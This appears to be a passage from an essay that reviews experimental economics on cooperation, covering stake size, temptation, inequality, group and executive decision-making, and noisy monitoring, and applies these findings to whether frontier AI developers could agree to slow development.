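Even two parties can fail to agree if one has to give up much more than the other, and AI developers have far more to give up than any player in a laboratory. The phrase "high stakes" covers three things that experimenters can change separately. They can multiply every payoff by ten, which leaves the dilemma otherwise unchanged. They can raise only the reward for defection, which makes defecting more tempting. Or they can give some players more than others.

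### Larger payoffs

The simplest test is to run the same game at two exchange rates, as Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2006) did in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* They had 120 high-school pupils in Cape Town play a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. Pupils in the low-stakes game earned about $11 on average, and those in the high-stakes game, where the exchange rate was five times higher, earned about $55. Pupils contributed 34.4 percent of their money at low stakes and 32.9 percent at high stakes.

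In a second game the pupils could also pay to reduce each other's earnings (economists call this peer punishment). Contributions were again almost the same at both stake levels, at 41.2 and 40.9 percent. A quarter of the pupils punished somebody when stakes were low, compared with 17 percent when stakes were high. That difference was not statistically significant, but a real drop of that size could easily go undetected in a sample of 120.

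People do seem to punish less once the stakes are raised far enough. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People often reject unfair offers, and for years experimenters found that they did so even when the sums were much larger than usual. List, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, then ran the game in Indian villages with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth several months' income. As the sum grew, people rejected offers of the same percentage less often, and at 20,000 rupees almost nobody rejected them.

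A person who rejects an offer of a tenth of 20 rupees gives up 2 rupees to punish a greedy partner, while rejecting a tenth of 20,000 means giving up 2,000. If AI developers are also less willing to punish when it costs them more, a weaker company might accept a poor share of a valuable agreement, which would make a deal easier to reach. But companies would also be less willing to give up billions to punish a company that broke the deal.

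The largest sums in studies of cooperation itself come from television. On the British show *Golden Balls*, two finalists talked briefly and then each secretly chose to split the jackpot or steal it. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed 574 of these decisions. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the largest was £100,150.

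About 53 percent of finalists split. The rate fell from 73 percent for jackpots of up to £500 to about 45 percent for larger ones, and was roughly level above £1,500. Large sums therefore reduced cooperation but did not eliminate it. At a rate of 45 percent, both members of a pair split only about 20 percent of the time, and four developers deciding independently at that rate would all hold back about 4 percent of the time.

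£500 counted as small, although the median British worker earned £397 a week. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts", because finalists who had hoped for tens of thousands no longer thought of hundreds as serious money. In the early episodes, before contestants had seen the show on television, doubling the largest jackpot they could have won made them about 12 percentage points more likely to split the one they got. The heads of AI companies may judge sums in a similar way. They might willingly spend $50 million on joint safety tests, because it is very little next to what they hope to earn, but still refuse to delay their best model.

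### From a jackpot to a trillion dollars

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in what AP described as the largest share offering ever (*Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). They closed 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), a one-day gain of roughly $200 billion. A funding round reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

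Even laboratory experiments with unusually large payoffs offer at most a few hundred dollars. The largest jackpot on the game show *Golden Balls* was about $175,000, and Anthropic's value is more than eight million times that. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic took in $11.5 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, it takes in the equivalent of the show's largest jackpot every two minutes. If a six-week delay cost Anthropic just 1 percent of its sales over those weeks, it would lose about $53 million, or roughly 300 such jackpots.

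Kocher and colleagues concluded that findings from ordinary laboratory stakes carry over to "considerable stakes", and thought this probably extended to exceptionally high ones. Their evidence covers a fivefold increase. On the television show, cooperation was level from about £1,500 to £100,150, a range of less than a hundredfold. A forecast about Anthropic would have to extrapolate from that range by a factor of millions. This is risky, because rejections in the ultimatum game also looked insensitive to stakes until researchers tried much larger sums.

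The gap is smaller if we compare stakes with what each player owns. About a fifth of the *Golden Balls* finalists played for more than a year's median pay, which may have mattered as much to them as a few billion dollars does to a company worth a trillion. But they kept their jobs and homes if they lost, whereas a developer that falls permanently behind might not survive. No experiment has tested cooperation at anything like these stakes, so the results can't show whether restraint would continue or vanish at a trillion dollars.

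### Temptation compared with reward

If an experimenter multiplies every payoff by a million, defection is a million times more profitable, but so is cooperation. To separate temptation from size, Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, used ratios. As before, $T$ is the payoff for defecting alone, $R$ for joint cooperation, $P$ for joint defection and $S$ for cooperating alone:

$$\text{temptation} = \frac{T-R}{T}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{P-S}{P}, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{R-P}{R}.$$

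Risk here means the danger of being the only one who cooperates. Efficiency is what the players gain if both cooperate instead of both defecting.

Mengel combined 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants in total. Risk best explained how much people cooperated in one-shot games, and temptation best explained it in games with a fixed number of rounds. In an LSE blog post, Mengel concludes that people fail to cooperate more often from fear of being exploited than from greed. *Golden Balls* fits this account. The temptation to steal is large, but a finalist whose partner steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no extra risk.

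Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, dispute Mengel's one-shot result. Some of Mengel's 73 one-shot games were not strict prisoner's dilemmas, and in others the two players earned at least as much in total when only one defected as when both cooperated. In the 36 games without either problem, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect on cooperation.

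They then designed eight games that varied one ratio at a time. British students and online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk played all eight, and about 1,600 other online workers played only one each. For each ratio, the table shows the average percentage who cooperated in the four games with the lower value and in the four with the higher value.

| What rises | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
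|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation, from 0.17 to 0.38 | 41 to 33 | 54 to 44 | 56 to 55 |
| Risk, from 0.55 to 0.90 | 38 to 36 | 50 to 48 | 56 to 55 |
| Efficiency, from 0.20 to 0.60 | 32 to 42 | 46 to 52 | 52 to 59 |

Only efficiency affected cooperation in every group. Temptation affected it among people who saw several games and could compare them, but not among people who saw just one. AI developers are in only one contest, but they watch its payoffs change every quarter, so they may be more like the people who could compare games. Their rivalry is also repeated, and Mengel found that temptation matters most in repeated games.

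The temptations in these experiments were mild. In the earlier example, where defection yielded 100 and joint restraint yielded 6, the temptation ratio is 0.94, far above the 0.38 that Gächter and colleagues tested. The temptation of a permanent lead in AI could therefore fall outside the tested range in relative as well as absolute terms.

### Players who have different amounts

Inequality makes agreement harder even when everyone would gain from it, because the players have to decide who cuts back by how much. In an unequal version of the eight-player token game, four players have 25 tokens each and the other four have 5 each. If everyone is selfish, the small players each put all 5 tokens into the pool and the large ones each put in about 10.4. The group's surplus, which is what players earn beyond the other market's flat rate, is still highest when the pool holds 36 tokens in total. The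 players can divide that total in several ways.

| Rule | Tokens in pool, large and small player | Surplus in cents, large and small player |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10.4 and 5 | 27 and 13 |
| Everyone gets the same share | 4.5 and 4.5 | 41 and 41 |
| Everyone cuts by the same percentage | 6.1 and 2.9 | 55 and 26 |
| Everyone cuts by the same number of tokens | 7.2 and 1.8 | 65 and 16 |

All eight players do better under any of these rules than with no rule. But the large players want equal cuts and the small players want equal shares, and each side can call the rule it prefers fair.

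In 1994, Steven Hackett, Edella Schlager and James Walker ran a commons experiment of this kind in which half of the eight players had three times as many tokens as the rest. Despite this inequality, groups that could talk face to face agreed on how to divide the cuts, and their earnings rose substantially. But the players were arguing over a few dollars, and none could put another out of business.

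People may be less willing to compromise when they believe they have earned their advantage. On another television show, three contestants had to divide a large jackpot into unequal shares. Van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues (2015) report in *Standing United or Falling Divided?* that contestants who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed more, conceded less and took home more. A company that built its lead through years of research will probably also feel that it has earned its position.

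Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues studied inequality in a 2011 experiment modelled on Milinski's climate game, with a 50 percent risk of losing everything if the group missed its target. In some groups, three players had to pay €4 in each of the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. This left the first three poorer, with €28 each, and the others richer, with €40 each. Everyone then chose freely how much to pay, and the group still needed €84 to reach its target. If everyone paid €14 more, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14. For all six to finish with the same amount, the rich had to pay €20 each and the poor €8.

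Five of ten groups reached the target when all players had the same amount, but only two of ten did when some were richer. When players could announce what they intended to pay, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal ones succeeded. With ten groups of each kind these figures are rough, but the pattern agrees with Hackett's, in that inequality did the most harm when players could not communicate. Unequal groups also did better when the rich players showed early on that they would pay more than the poor.

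### When inequality helps

Oliver Hauser and colleagues, in their 2019 paper *Social dilemmas among unequals*, found that some inequality can make cooperation easier. In the two-player version of their model, player $i$ has $e_i$ dollars in each round. Every dollar that $i$ pays into the pot grows to $r_i$ dollars, which the players split equally. If both follow a grim trigger, full cooperation can last only if, for both players,

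$$\delta\,\frac{r_j e_j}{2} \ge e_i\left(1-\frac{r_i}{2}\right).$$

The right side is what player $i$ saves in a round by not paying. The left side is δ times what $i$ loses in each later round when player $j$ stops paying too. A rich player saves a lot by defecting and loses little when a poor partner retaliates, so the condition is harder for the rich player to meet. The next table applies the condition to $100 divided between two players.

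| Dollars for each player | What each player's dollar grows to | Lowest δ that allows full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.60 and 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.60 and 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 90 and 10 | 1.60 and 1.60 | Impossible |
| 50 and 50 | 1.90 and 1.30 | 0.37 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.90 and 1.30 | 0.23 |
| 25 and 75 | 1.90 and 1.30 | Impossible |

Extreme inequality rules out cooperation between equally productive players. But if one player's contributions do more good, cooperation is easiest when that player also has more money. Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with people, where groups earned most when the more productive player was richer, and cooperation soon broke down when the less productive player was richer.

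For AI developers, productivity would mean how much each dollar's worth of delay lowers the danger to everyone. The leader's delay probably lowers it most, because the leader's models are the first to reach any dangerous level of ability. This is the favourable kind of inequality, because the most productive developers are also rich. But it helps only if followers can hurt the leader by retaliating, and a leader with a secure lead would lose little if a distant follower stopped cooperating.

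### Leaders, followers and late entrants

Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader and a late entrant is a year behind. If all three drop to half speed, the leader probably loses the most money because it has the most sales, but it keeps its place. The follower now needs six months to reach the leader's present level instead of three. The entrant needs two years instead of one and has to pay for chips and staff all that time without a competitive product, so it may give up the most relative to its size.

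A cap on capability has the opposite effect. If nobody may go beyond the leader's present level, the follower catches up in three months and the entrant in a year, and the leader loses its whole advantage. A leader should therefore prefer a speed limit, and a follower should prefer a cap on capability. The entrant would like an exemption until it has caught up. These preferences resemble those in the token game, where the players with the most tokens wanted equal cuts and the others wanted equal shares.

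Amodei's proposals fit this pattern. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes a passage about agreements between countries in which he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". That is true for whoever is ahead, but a country or company that is behind would be agreeing to stay behind for longer. It could reasonably refuse even if, as the race experiment suggests, falling behind does not reliably make people more reckless.

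A leader could make a speed limit more acceptable by slowing down more than the others or by sharing its safety research and computing power with them. In Tavoni's experiment, the rich players in successful groups did something similar by paying more early on. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a similar gesture, but a small one for a company of its size.

### When everyone could lose

Someone might object that all these comparisons leave out the most important stake, the risk of a shared catastrophe, which gives every developer a reason to hold back and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

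The experiments partly support this. A disaster that becomes more likely when everyone races increases the advantage of joint restraint over joint racing. Gächter and colleagues call this advantage efficiency, and it was the only feature of the payoffs that raised cooperation in every group they tested.

But a company that cares only about its own value weighs the danger against its prize. Suppose a company is worth $V$, and a shortcut would add $g$ to its value but also add a probability $q$ of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. The shortcut pays as long as

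$$q < \frac{g}{V+g}.$$

A company worth $1.5 trillion that could gain $20 billion would accept an added risk of shared catastrophe of up to about 1.3 percent. A late entrant worth $10 billion that could double its value would accept up to 50 percent. Multiplying both the gain and the company's value by a thousand changes neither percentage. The threat of a shared catastrophe therefore restrains an established leader much more than a company with little to lose, and even the leader would accept a risk that most of the public would find appalling.

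The people who run these companies would also die in the worst disasters, and the founder of a small company presumably fears death as much as the head of a large one. This shared fear is the best reason to expect very high stakes to make developers careful. But it would restrain only people who think the danger is real and that their own company would add to it, and it doesn't settle who should slow down most. In Tavoni's experiment, all the players stood to lose their savings, and the rich ones stood to lose more, yet eight of the ten unequal groups that could not discuss their contributions missed the target.

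## Companies instead of individuals

An AI company may race even if its head fears a catastrophe. Groups of people make its decisions, mostly with other people's money, and owners can press for profit by replacing directors or selling their shares. The company's leaders also differ from the average student participant, because they were selected for their jobs. Any of these differences could make a company behave differently from an individual in a laboratory experiment, though not always worse.

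### Deciding in a group

Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans (2009), in *The tragedy of the commons revisited*, compared individuals with groups of three in a commons where heavy use now leaves less for later. In one part, each player, whether a person or a group, harvested alone, which showed how well it planned. In the other, several players harvested from the same pool.

Groups were less short-sighted than individuals when they had no rivals, but more competitive when they did. Groups that voted by majority used the shared pool less efficiently than individuals did. Gillet and colleagues traced this to the member with the middle view, who had the deciding vote and abandoned her original preference early on when the pool was shrinking. Groups that had to be unanimous at first used the pool more efficiently than individuals, but they quickly became more competitive as they repeated the game.

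Similarly, a management team at an AI company might understand the long-term danger better than any one member would alone, but still vote to speed up development once it sees rivals pulling ahead.

The effect of the voting rule is less clear. In a public goods game, Sauermann and Glassmann (2014, *Restraining free-riders*) found that groups deciding by majority vote contributed about as much as individuals, while groups that had to decide unanimously contributed significantly less. They attribute the difference to selfish members, who personality research suggests give way less easily. A majority can outvote these members, but a unanimity rule gives them a veto.

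The next table shows how much this could matter if a quarter of people are egoists, groups form at random, and an egoist with a veto always prevails.

| Who decides | Chance that an egoist's preference prevails |
|---|---|
| One person | 25% |
| Three people, by majority | 16% |
| Three people, unanimously | 58% |
| Nine people, by majority | 5% |
| Nine people, unanimously | 92% |

By this arithmetic, majority groups should cooperate more than individuals. Neither experiment found that, so being in a group probably also changes what people want, or at least what they will vote for.

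Psychologists had found something similar in other games. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons from games that give players reasons both to cooperate and to compete, and found that groups generally competed harder with each other than individuals did. Sauermann and Glassmann write that this is usually explained by greed and fear. Greed plays a larger part in groups because members can support one another in a selfish choice, and no one member can be blamed for it. Fear does too, because people expect groups to be competitive and try to protect themselves. The experiment in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* fits both explanations, since two individuals made fewer competitive choices than pairings that involved a group, and two groups made the most.

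Wildschut and colleagues also found that the difference between groups and individuals was larger when members made a joint decision, when the conflict of interest was severe and when the two sides could communicate freely. All three conditions describe AI companies fairly well. (Communication could help both groups and individuals but help individuals more, so this result doesn't mean that it does harm.) The difference was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate, so that cooperation was met with cooperation. An AI company whose rivals reliably matched its restraint might therefore behave more like the individuals in the commons games.

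The economists Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude from a review of mostly laboratory work that groups behave more as standard game theory predicts than individuals do, and that biases, mental limits and social considerations affect groups less.

If groups follow standard theory more closely than individuals do, they should defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the theory predicts defection. In the token game, though, students with 25 tokens each did far worse than purely selfish players would have. Companies that made fewer mistakes than those students would damage the commons less, even without showing any restraint. But in the experiment by Gillet and colleagues, groups that decided by majority planned better than individuals and still managed the shared pool worse, so better planning may not protect the commons.

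The pattern also has exceptions. *Suggested further reading*, the annotated list that goes with Charness and Sutter's review, includes an experiment by Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter in which one side offers a wage and the other chooses how hard to work. Groups that discussed their choice by electronic chat offered lower wages and worked less than individuals, but groups that talked face to face worked significantly harder than individuals. In another experiment on the list, pairs of people divided money with a powerless recipient, and when the partners disagreed, the more generous one had more influence. In a later experiment, however, groups of three gave almost 40 percent less than individuals.

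So groups tend to compete harder than individuals, but not consistently enough to predict a company's conduct from the fact that a committee runs it. The laboratory groups were also tiny and temporary, whereas a real management team has worked together for years and can ask its lawyers and engineers what a rival is likely to do.

### Acting for other people

Companies usually deal with each other through one person at a time. In *Coping with noise in social dilemmas* (2017), Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues had 294 students play 35 rounds of a two-player game, either for themselves or as the representative of a university team. In each round, a player had ten coins and could give any number to the other player. A coin was worth 50 cents to its owner and €1 to the other player, so the pair earned the most if both gave everything.

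The other player was really a computer program. It gave six coins in the first round and then copied whatever the student had just given. Half of the students also played with noise, meaning that in every fourth round the computer took three coins off one player's gift. The recipient could not tell whether the small gift was deliberate.

| Coins given, on average | Playing for themselves | Representing a team |
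|---|---|---|
| First round, without noise | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Later rounds, without noise | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| First round, with noise | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Later rounds, with noise | 5.8 | 5.0 |

Representatives started out slightly less generous, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They then caught up completely, but only without noise. Reinders Folmer and colleagues attribute the lasting gap under noise to suspicion, because representatives were less likely to think well of the other player and so to forgive a small gift. The students were playing for tickets in a raffle for a €15 book voucher, so the experiment is weak evidence about delegates with billions at stake. But it suggests that acting for others need not reduce cooperation when each side can see clearly what the other has done.

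Responsibility for others can also make people cautious, and caution may work against restraint. In a stag hunt experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson, one member of each pair chose for both. About a third of participants changed their behaviour when they were responsible for somebody else, and nearly 90 percent of those switched to the less risky option, which is to hunt the rabbit rather than cooperate to hunt the stag.

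For an AI company, racing is the equivalent of hunting the rabbit. A chief executive who would personally take a chance on a rival's promise may feel less entitled to risk shareholders' savings and employees' jobs on it, so even a careful person can race out of a sense of duty.

*Cartel formation and pricing* (Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans, 2011) reports a result that points the other way. In its experiment, firms competed on price after a chance to form non-binding cartels. Single individuals ran some of the firms, and the others decided by majority, by consensus or through a chief executive. The firms formed cartels equally often under every arrangement, but those with chief executives kept their prices higher, meaning they cheated on the cartel less often. If this result carries over to AI companies, a deal among them would be more likely to hold if their chief executives made the decisions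 than if their boards did. But a cartel that keeps prices up makes money for the firm, so a loyal chief executive has a reason to respect it that might not apply to a slowdown whose benefits go mostly to other people.

### How executives play

In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Fehr and List (2004) tested whether executives are more selfish than students by having 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills and 126 students play a trust game. The first player chooses how many of ten tokens to send to an anonymous second player, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. If both are selfish, the second player returns nothing, so the first sends nothing.

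The executives sent 5.9 tokens on average and the students 4.0. The executives returned 44 percent of the tripled sum, compared with 32 percent for the students. Every token sent creates two more, so the executives achieved about 59 percent of the possible joint gain and the students 40 percent. The stakes were ten times higher for the executives, to allow for their higher incomes, and they earned about $65 each.

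In a second version, the first player could threaten a fine of four tokens if the second player returned less than the first player asked for. The threat backfired. Executives returned 33 percent of the tripled sum when another executive threatened the fine, and 61 percent when the other executive could have threatened it but chose not to. The 61 percent was higher than the return when no fine was possible. Most people still threatened the fine, though fewer executives (61 percent) than students (79 percent) did.

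The executives were also older, richer and more often male than the other group, and they came from a single industry. Holm, Nee and Opper (2020), in *Strategic decisions*, made a fairer comparison by matching 200 chief executives of private manufacturing firms in Shanghai and Wenzhou with 200 other people of similar age, sex and education from the same neighbourhoods. Most of these executives had founded their firms and owned them, which makes them a better parallel for AI founders than salaried managers would be.

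The executives and a control group of their neighbours played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Joint cooperation paid 250 yuan each, joint defection paid 100 each, and a player who defected alone got 400 while the other got 50. The executives cooperated significantly more than their neighbours. They were also less aggressive in two other games, and their expected earnings across the three games were 11 to 44 percent higher. They expected more cooperation from one another than the neighbours did, and their guesses about one another were more accurate on average.

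Holm and colleagues list eight earlier studies of business people. One found that managers at a drug company cooperated more than students in a team task, and another found that self-employed people shirked as much as everyone else. Guillaume Fréchette's 2015 review of experiments with professionals found that these experiments usually lead to much the same conclusions as experiments with students. So there is decent evidence that people who run companies are at least as cooperative as other people, and some evidence that they are more cooperative.

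Experienced negotiators may be harder to satisfy, though. In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 senior people from policy and business play the ultimatum game. These participants rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did, and those with more experience made higher demands. A willingness to lose money over an unfair offer can discourage cheating, but it can also wreck an agreement between a leader and a follower who disagree about what is fair.

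How much of this applies to the heads of AI companies depends on why executives cooperate more, which Holm and colleagues leave open. Perhaps cooperative people are better at building firms, or uncooperative people go out of business. Perhaps running a firm teaches people that cooperation benefits them, because they deal with the same suppliers and customers year after year. If executives learned to cooperate from repeated dealings, they could stop cooperating in a contest they think someone will win permanently.

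Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma was also fairly easy. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 150 yuan, or about $24, and one who cooperated alone ended up only 50 yuan worse off than if both had defected. Most importantly, the executives in both studies were playing with their own winnings, and no shareholder was watching. The results are therefore good evidence of how the executives behave as individuals but weak evidence of how they behave in their jobs.

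Selection also acts on companies. A developer that slows down enough stops being a frontier developer, and its cautious founder is no longer in the group whose restraint matters. The coffee mills faced no comparable selection, because a mill can survive for decades without being among the three fastest in the world.

### Owners, charters and founders

In September 2026, ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were moving toward very large share offerings, but that OpenAI would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts. AP reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. A listing doesn't by itself oblige a company to race, because American courts give directors wide freedom to make decisions that cost money now, as long as they act in good faith and on proper information. The financial pressure is stronger. If the share price falls, raising money becomes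 more expensive, and staff paid partly in shares become poorer and easier for rivals to hire.

Some AI companies have unusual legal forms that are meant to weaken this pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. In 2023 Anthropic also created a trust with the power to eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in 2025, controlled by a non-profit foundation.

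A little algebra shows what such a charter can do. Let a delay cost the company $C$, reduce its own expected losses from a disaster by $b$, and reduce everybody else's by $B$. A company that counts only its own money delays if $b$ is greater than $C$. If its directors give the losses of others a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, it delays when

$$w \ge \frac{C-b}{B}.$$

In the earlier invented example, a delay costs the company $1 billion and saves it $300 million. If it also saves everyone else $20 billion, the directors need to give those savings a weight of only 3.5 percent to justify the delay, so even a slight concern for the public is enough. But if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, the delay may achieve only a twentieth as much. The company then saves $15 million and everyone else saves $1 billion, which raises the required weight to 98.5 percent. A charter that makes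 a company care about the public does not make its delay any more useful when nobody else delays.

The law doesn't set the weight either. Directors can claim to have balanced the interests whether they choose 1 percent or 50 percent. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, not the public whose losses make up $B$.

Founders can have more freedom than any charter gives. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, that carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through the same kind of share. Other shareholders cannot vote these founders out for giving up profit. This makes the experiments with single decision-makers more relevant to those companies, and the results with executives are mildly encouraging. But restraint then depends heavily on one person's judgement, and shareholders are equally unable to remove a founder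 who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### What staff can change

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the speed of AI development. It warns that AI capabilities may soon advance faster than people can understand or control them, and that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but it does not ask any employer to slow down.

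The statement is evidence that many people inside these companies would like something their companies are not doing. It cannot show what the typical employee thinks, because the signers chose to sign, and Google alone employs many times as many people as signed. Signing also does not commit anyone to a slowdown, since the statement asks only for the option of one.

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* include Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, so the gap is also not simply between worried staff and reckless bosses. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player prefers joint restraint to joint racing but still races. Someone with those preferences could sincerely sign the statement and go back to work on the next model. Leo Gao of OpenAI makes nearly this point in a comment on the statement, writing that "no individual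 actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Staff have power over their employer because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Staff pressure can end one company's part in a project, but it usually doesn't end the project itself.

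Staff don't always push towards caution, either. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he was reinstated, and he returned within five days. They had various reasons, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the dismissal had put in doubt. The board had full formal control of the company, but in practice could not use it against nearly everyone who worked there.

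Resigning in protest can draw attention to a danger. ABC News notes that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning shortly before the chief executives called for slower development in September, though the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other. But resignations can also turn a majority in favour of delay into a minority. If 60 of 100 researchers favour a delay and 30 of those 60 resign, only 30 of the remaining 70 favour it.

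Pressure at several companies at once could achieve more. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, writes that he signed the statement partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He means that people at each company know that people at the others also see the need, and know that this knowledge is mutual. Like any gain in trust, common knowledge could be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wants the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved, and staff could press their employers to do this.

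Researchers may not have long to influence their companies by threatening to walk out. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The more of that research AI does, the less a company loses if its researchers leave.

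## Defection that rivals cannot verify

Employees can often tell whether their company is keeping a promise to slow down, but its rivals usually can't. This problem hardly arises in most commons games. In the eight-player token game, players could tell from each round's total that somebody had put in too much, though not who.

In economics, monitoring is perfect when every player sees exactly what the others did, and imperfect when players see only noisy or partial signs of it. Imperfect monitoring is public if all players see the same signs and private if they see different ones. Fishers who know only the size of the shared stock have noisy public monitoring, because either cheating or a cold spring could have shrunk the stock. If each fisher knows only what he happened to see at sea, monitoring is private.

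Private monitoring makes retaliation harder to interpret. Suppose developer A hears from a job applicant that developer B has broken an agreement, and A speeds up in response. Developer C, which heard nothing about B, sees only that A has sped up and may take this for the first breach.

Nothing that matters for restraint among AI developers comes close to perfect monitoring.

| Activity | What outsiders can see | Closest type of monitoring |
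|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Data centres and their power supply, but not what the chips are doing | Noisy public |
| Internal use of models | Incidents, leaks and whatever the company discloses | Mostly private |
| Research on algorithms | Published papers, hiring and rumours, often months late | Mostly private, sometimes almost none |
| Safety effort | Tests and policies that the company chooses to publish | Noisy public, with much hidden |

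### Experiments with noise

Noise does damage even when nobody cheats. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma with $T=10$, $R=6$ and $P=2$, in which both developers follow a grim trigger. Suppose that a breach sets off the trigger with probability $d$, and that a false alarm sets it off with probability $f$ when both have held back. Restraint then pays if

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{(1-f)(T-R) + (d-f)(R-P)}.$$

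If the developers detect 80 percent of breaches and have false alarms in 10 percent of rounds, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation rises only from 0.5 to 0.625. But the first false alarm ends cooperation for good, so when δ is 0.9, the value of restraint falls from 60 to about 41 even if both developers keep their word.

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had pairs of students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted ten rounds on average. After each round both students saw the same number, which tended to be higher when they had cooperated. Across five noise levels, the number ranged from completely reliable to completely uninformative. In theory, some cooperation was possible at the three lowest levels and none at the two highest.

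Students cooperated less as noise rose. At the second-highest level they cooperated no more than students who played only once, and with no information they cooperated even less. With experience, students learned to cooperate when noise was low and to defect when it was high. Most seem to have followed a simple rule, cooperating if the latest number was above some threshold and defecting if it was below. Under this rule, one good number is enough to restore cooperation.

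In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), however, players sustained cooperation under noisy public and noisy private monitoring as well as under perfect monitoring. They were more lenient when monitoring was imperfect, which offset part of the damage from noise.

Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber reached a similar result in 2012 with a different kind of noise. In their main games, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players saw the resulting move but not the one the other player had intended. In the games where cooperation was worth sustaining, the successful strategies tolerated a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after retaliating. When the rewards for cooperating were highest, players cooperated about 60 percent of the time with this much noise, and about 80 percent with half as much or none.

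Letting one defection pass is sensible because accidents rarely happen twice in a row. If one move in eight goes wrong by chance, two consecutive moves both go wrong only once in 64 times. But leniency also lets a deliberate cheat go unpunished once. That does little harm in a repeated game, but in the laboratory race for a single prize, one unanswered shortcut was enough to win.

Late information may harm cooperation less than unreliable information. Aoyagi and Fréchette mention an experiment by Timothy Cason and Feisal Khan in which players learned exactly what the others had contributed, but only after a delay. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in groups that found out immediately. For AI developers, an accurate report six months late could still support restraint, provided that nobody can build a permanent lead in that time.

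### Fines on an unreliable record

When people can see each other's actions, they generally contribute more if they can also fine each other. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) tested whether this holds when the information about actions is noisy, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*. In their experiment, 339 students in Sydney played a public goods game for 50 rounds in groups of three. Each round, a student received 20 tokens and either kept or contributed all of them. Contributing gave every member of the group 10 points.

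In some groups the record of contributions was accurate. In others, a contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing as "no contribution", but a student who kept the tokens never appeared as a contributor. Some groups could also fine their members. For each point the punisher spent, a regular fine took 3 points from the target and a strong fine took 6. The table shows averages per student per round.

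| Fines available | Record | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Points spent on fining others | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accurate | 5.6 | none | 22.8 |
| None | Noisy | 4.0 | none | 22.0 |
| Regular | Accurate | 12.4 | 0.64 | 23.7 |
| Regular | Noisy | 9.6 | 1.45 | 19.1 |
| Strong | Accurate | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25.5 |
| Strong | Noisy | 16.0 | 0.65 | 23.5 |

Students would have earned 20 points a round if nobody had contributed or fined anybody. With regular fines and a noisy record, they earned less, because contributions gained each of them about 4.8 points while fines destroyed nearly 6. With an accurate record, the same fines did no harm, and strong fines brought the students close to full cooperation.

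Only some of these differences are statistically solid. Among groups with regular fines, noise lowered earnings significantly (p = 0.024). The evidence that groups under noise earned less with regular fines than with no fines is weaker. The paper's summary calls that loss significant, but a simple test of group averages gives p = 0.32.

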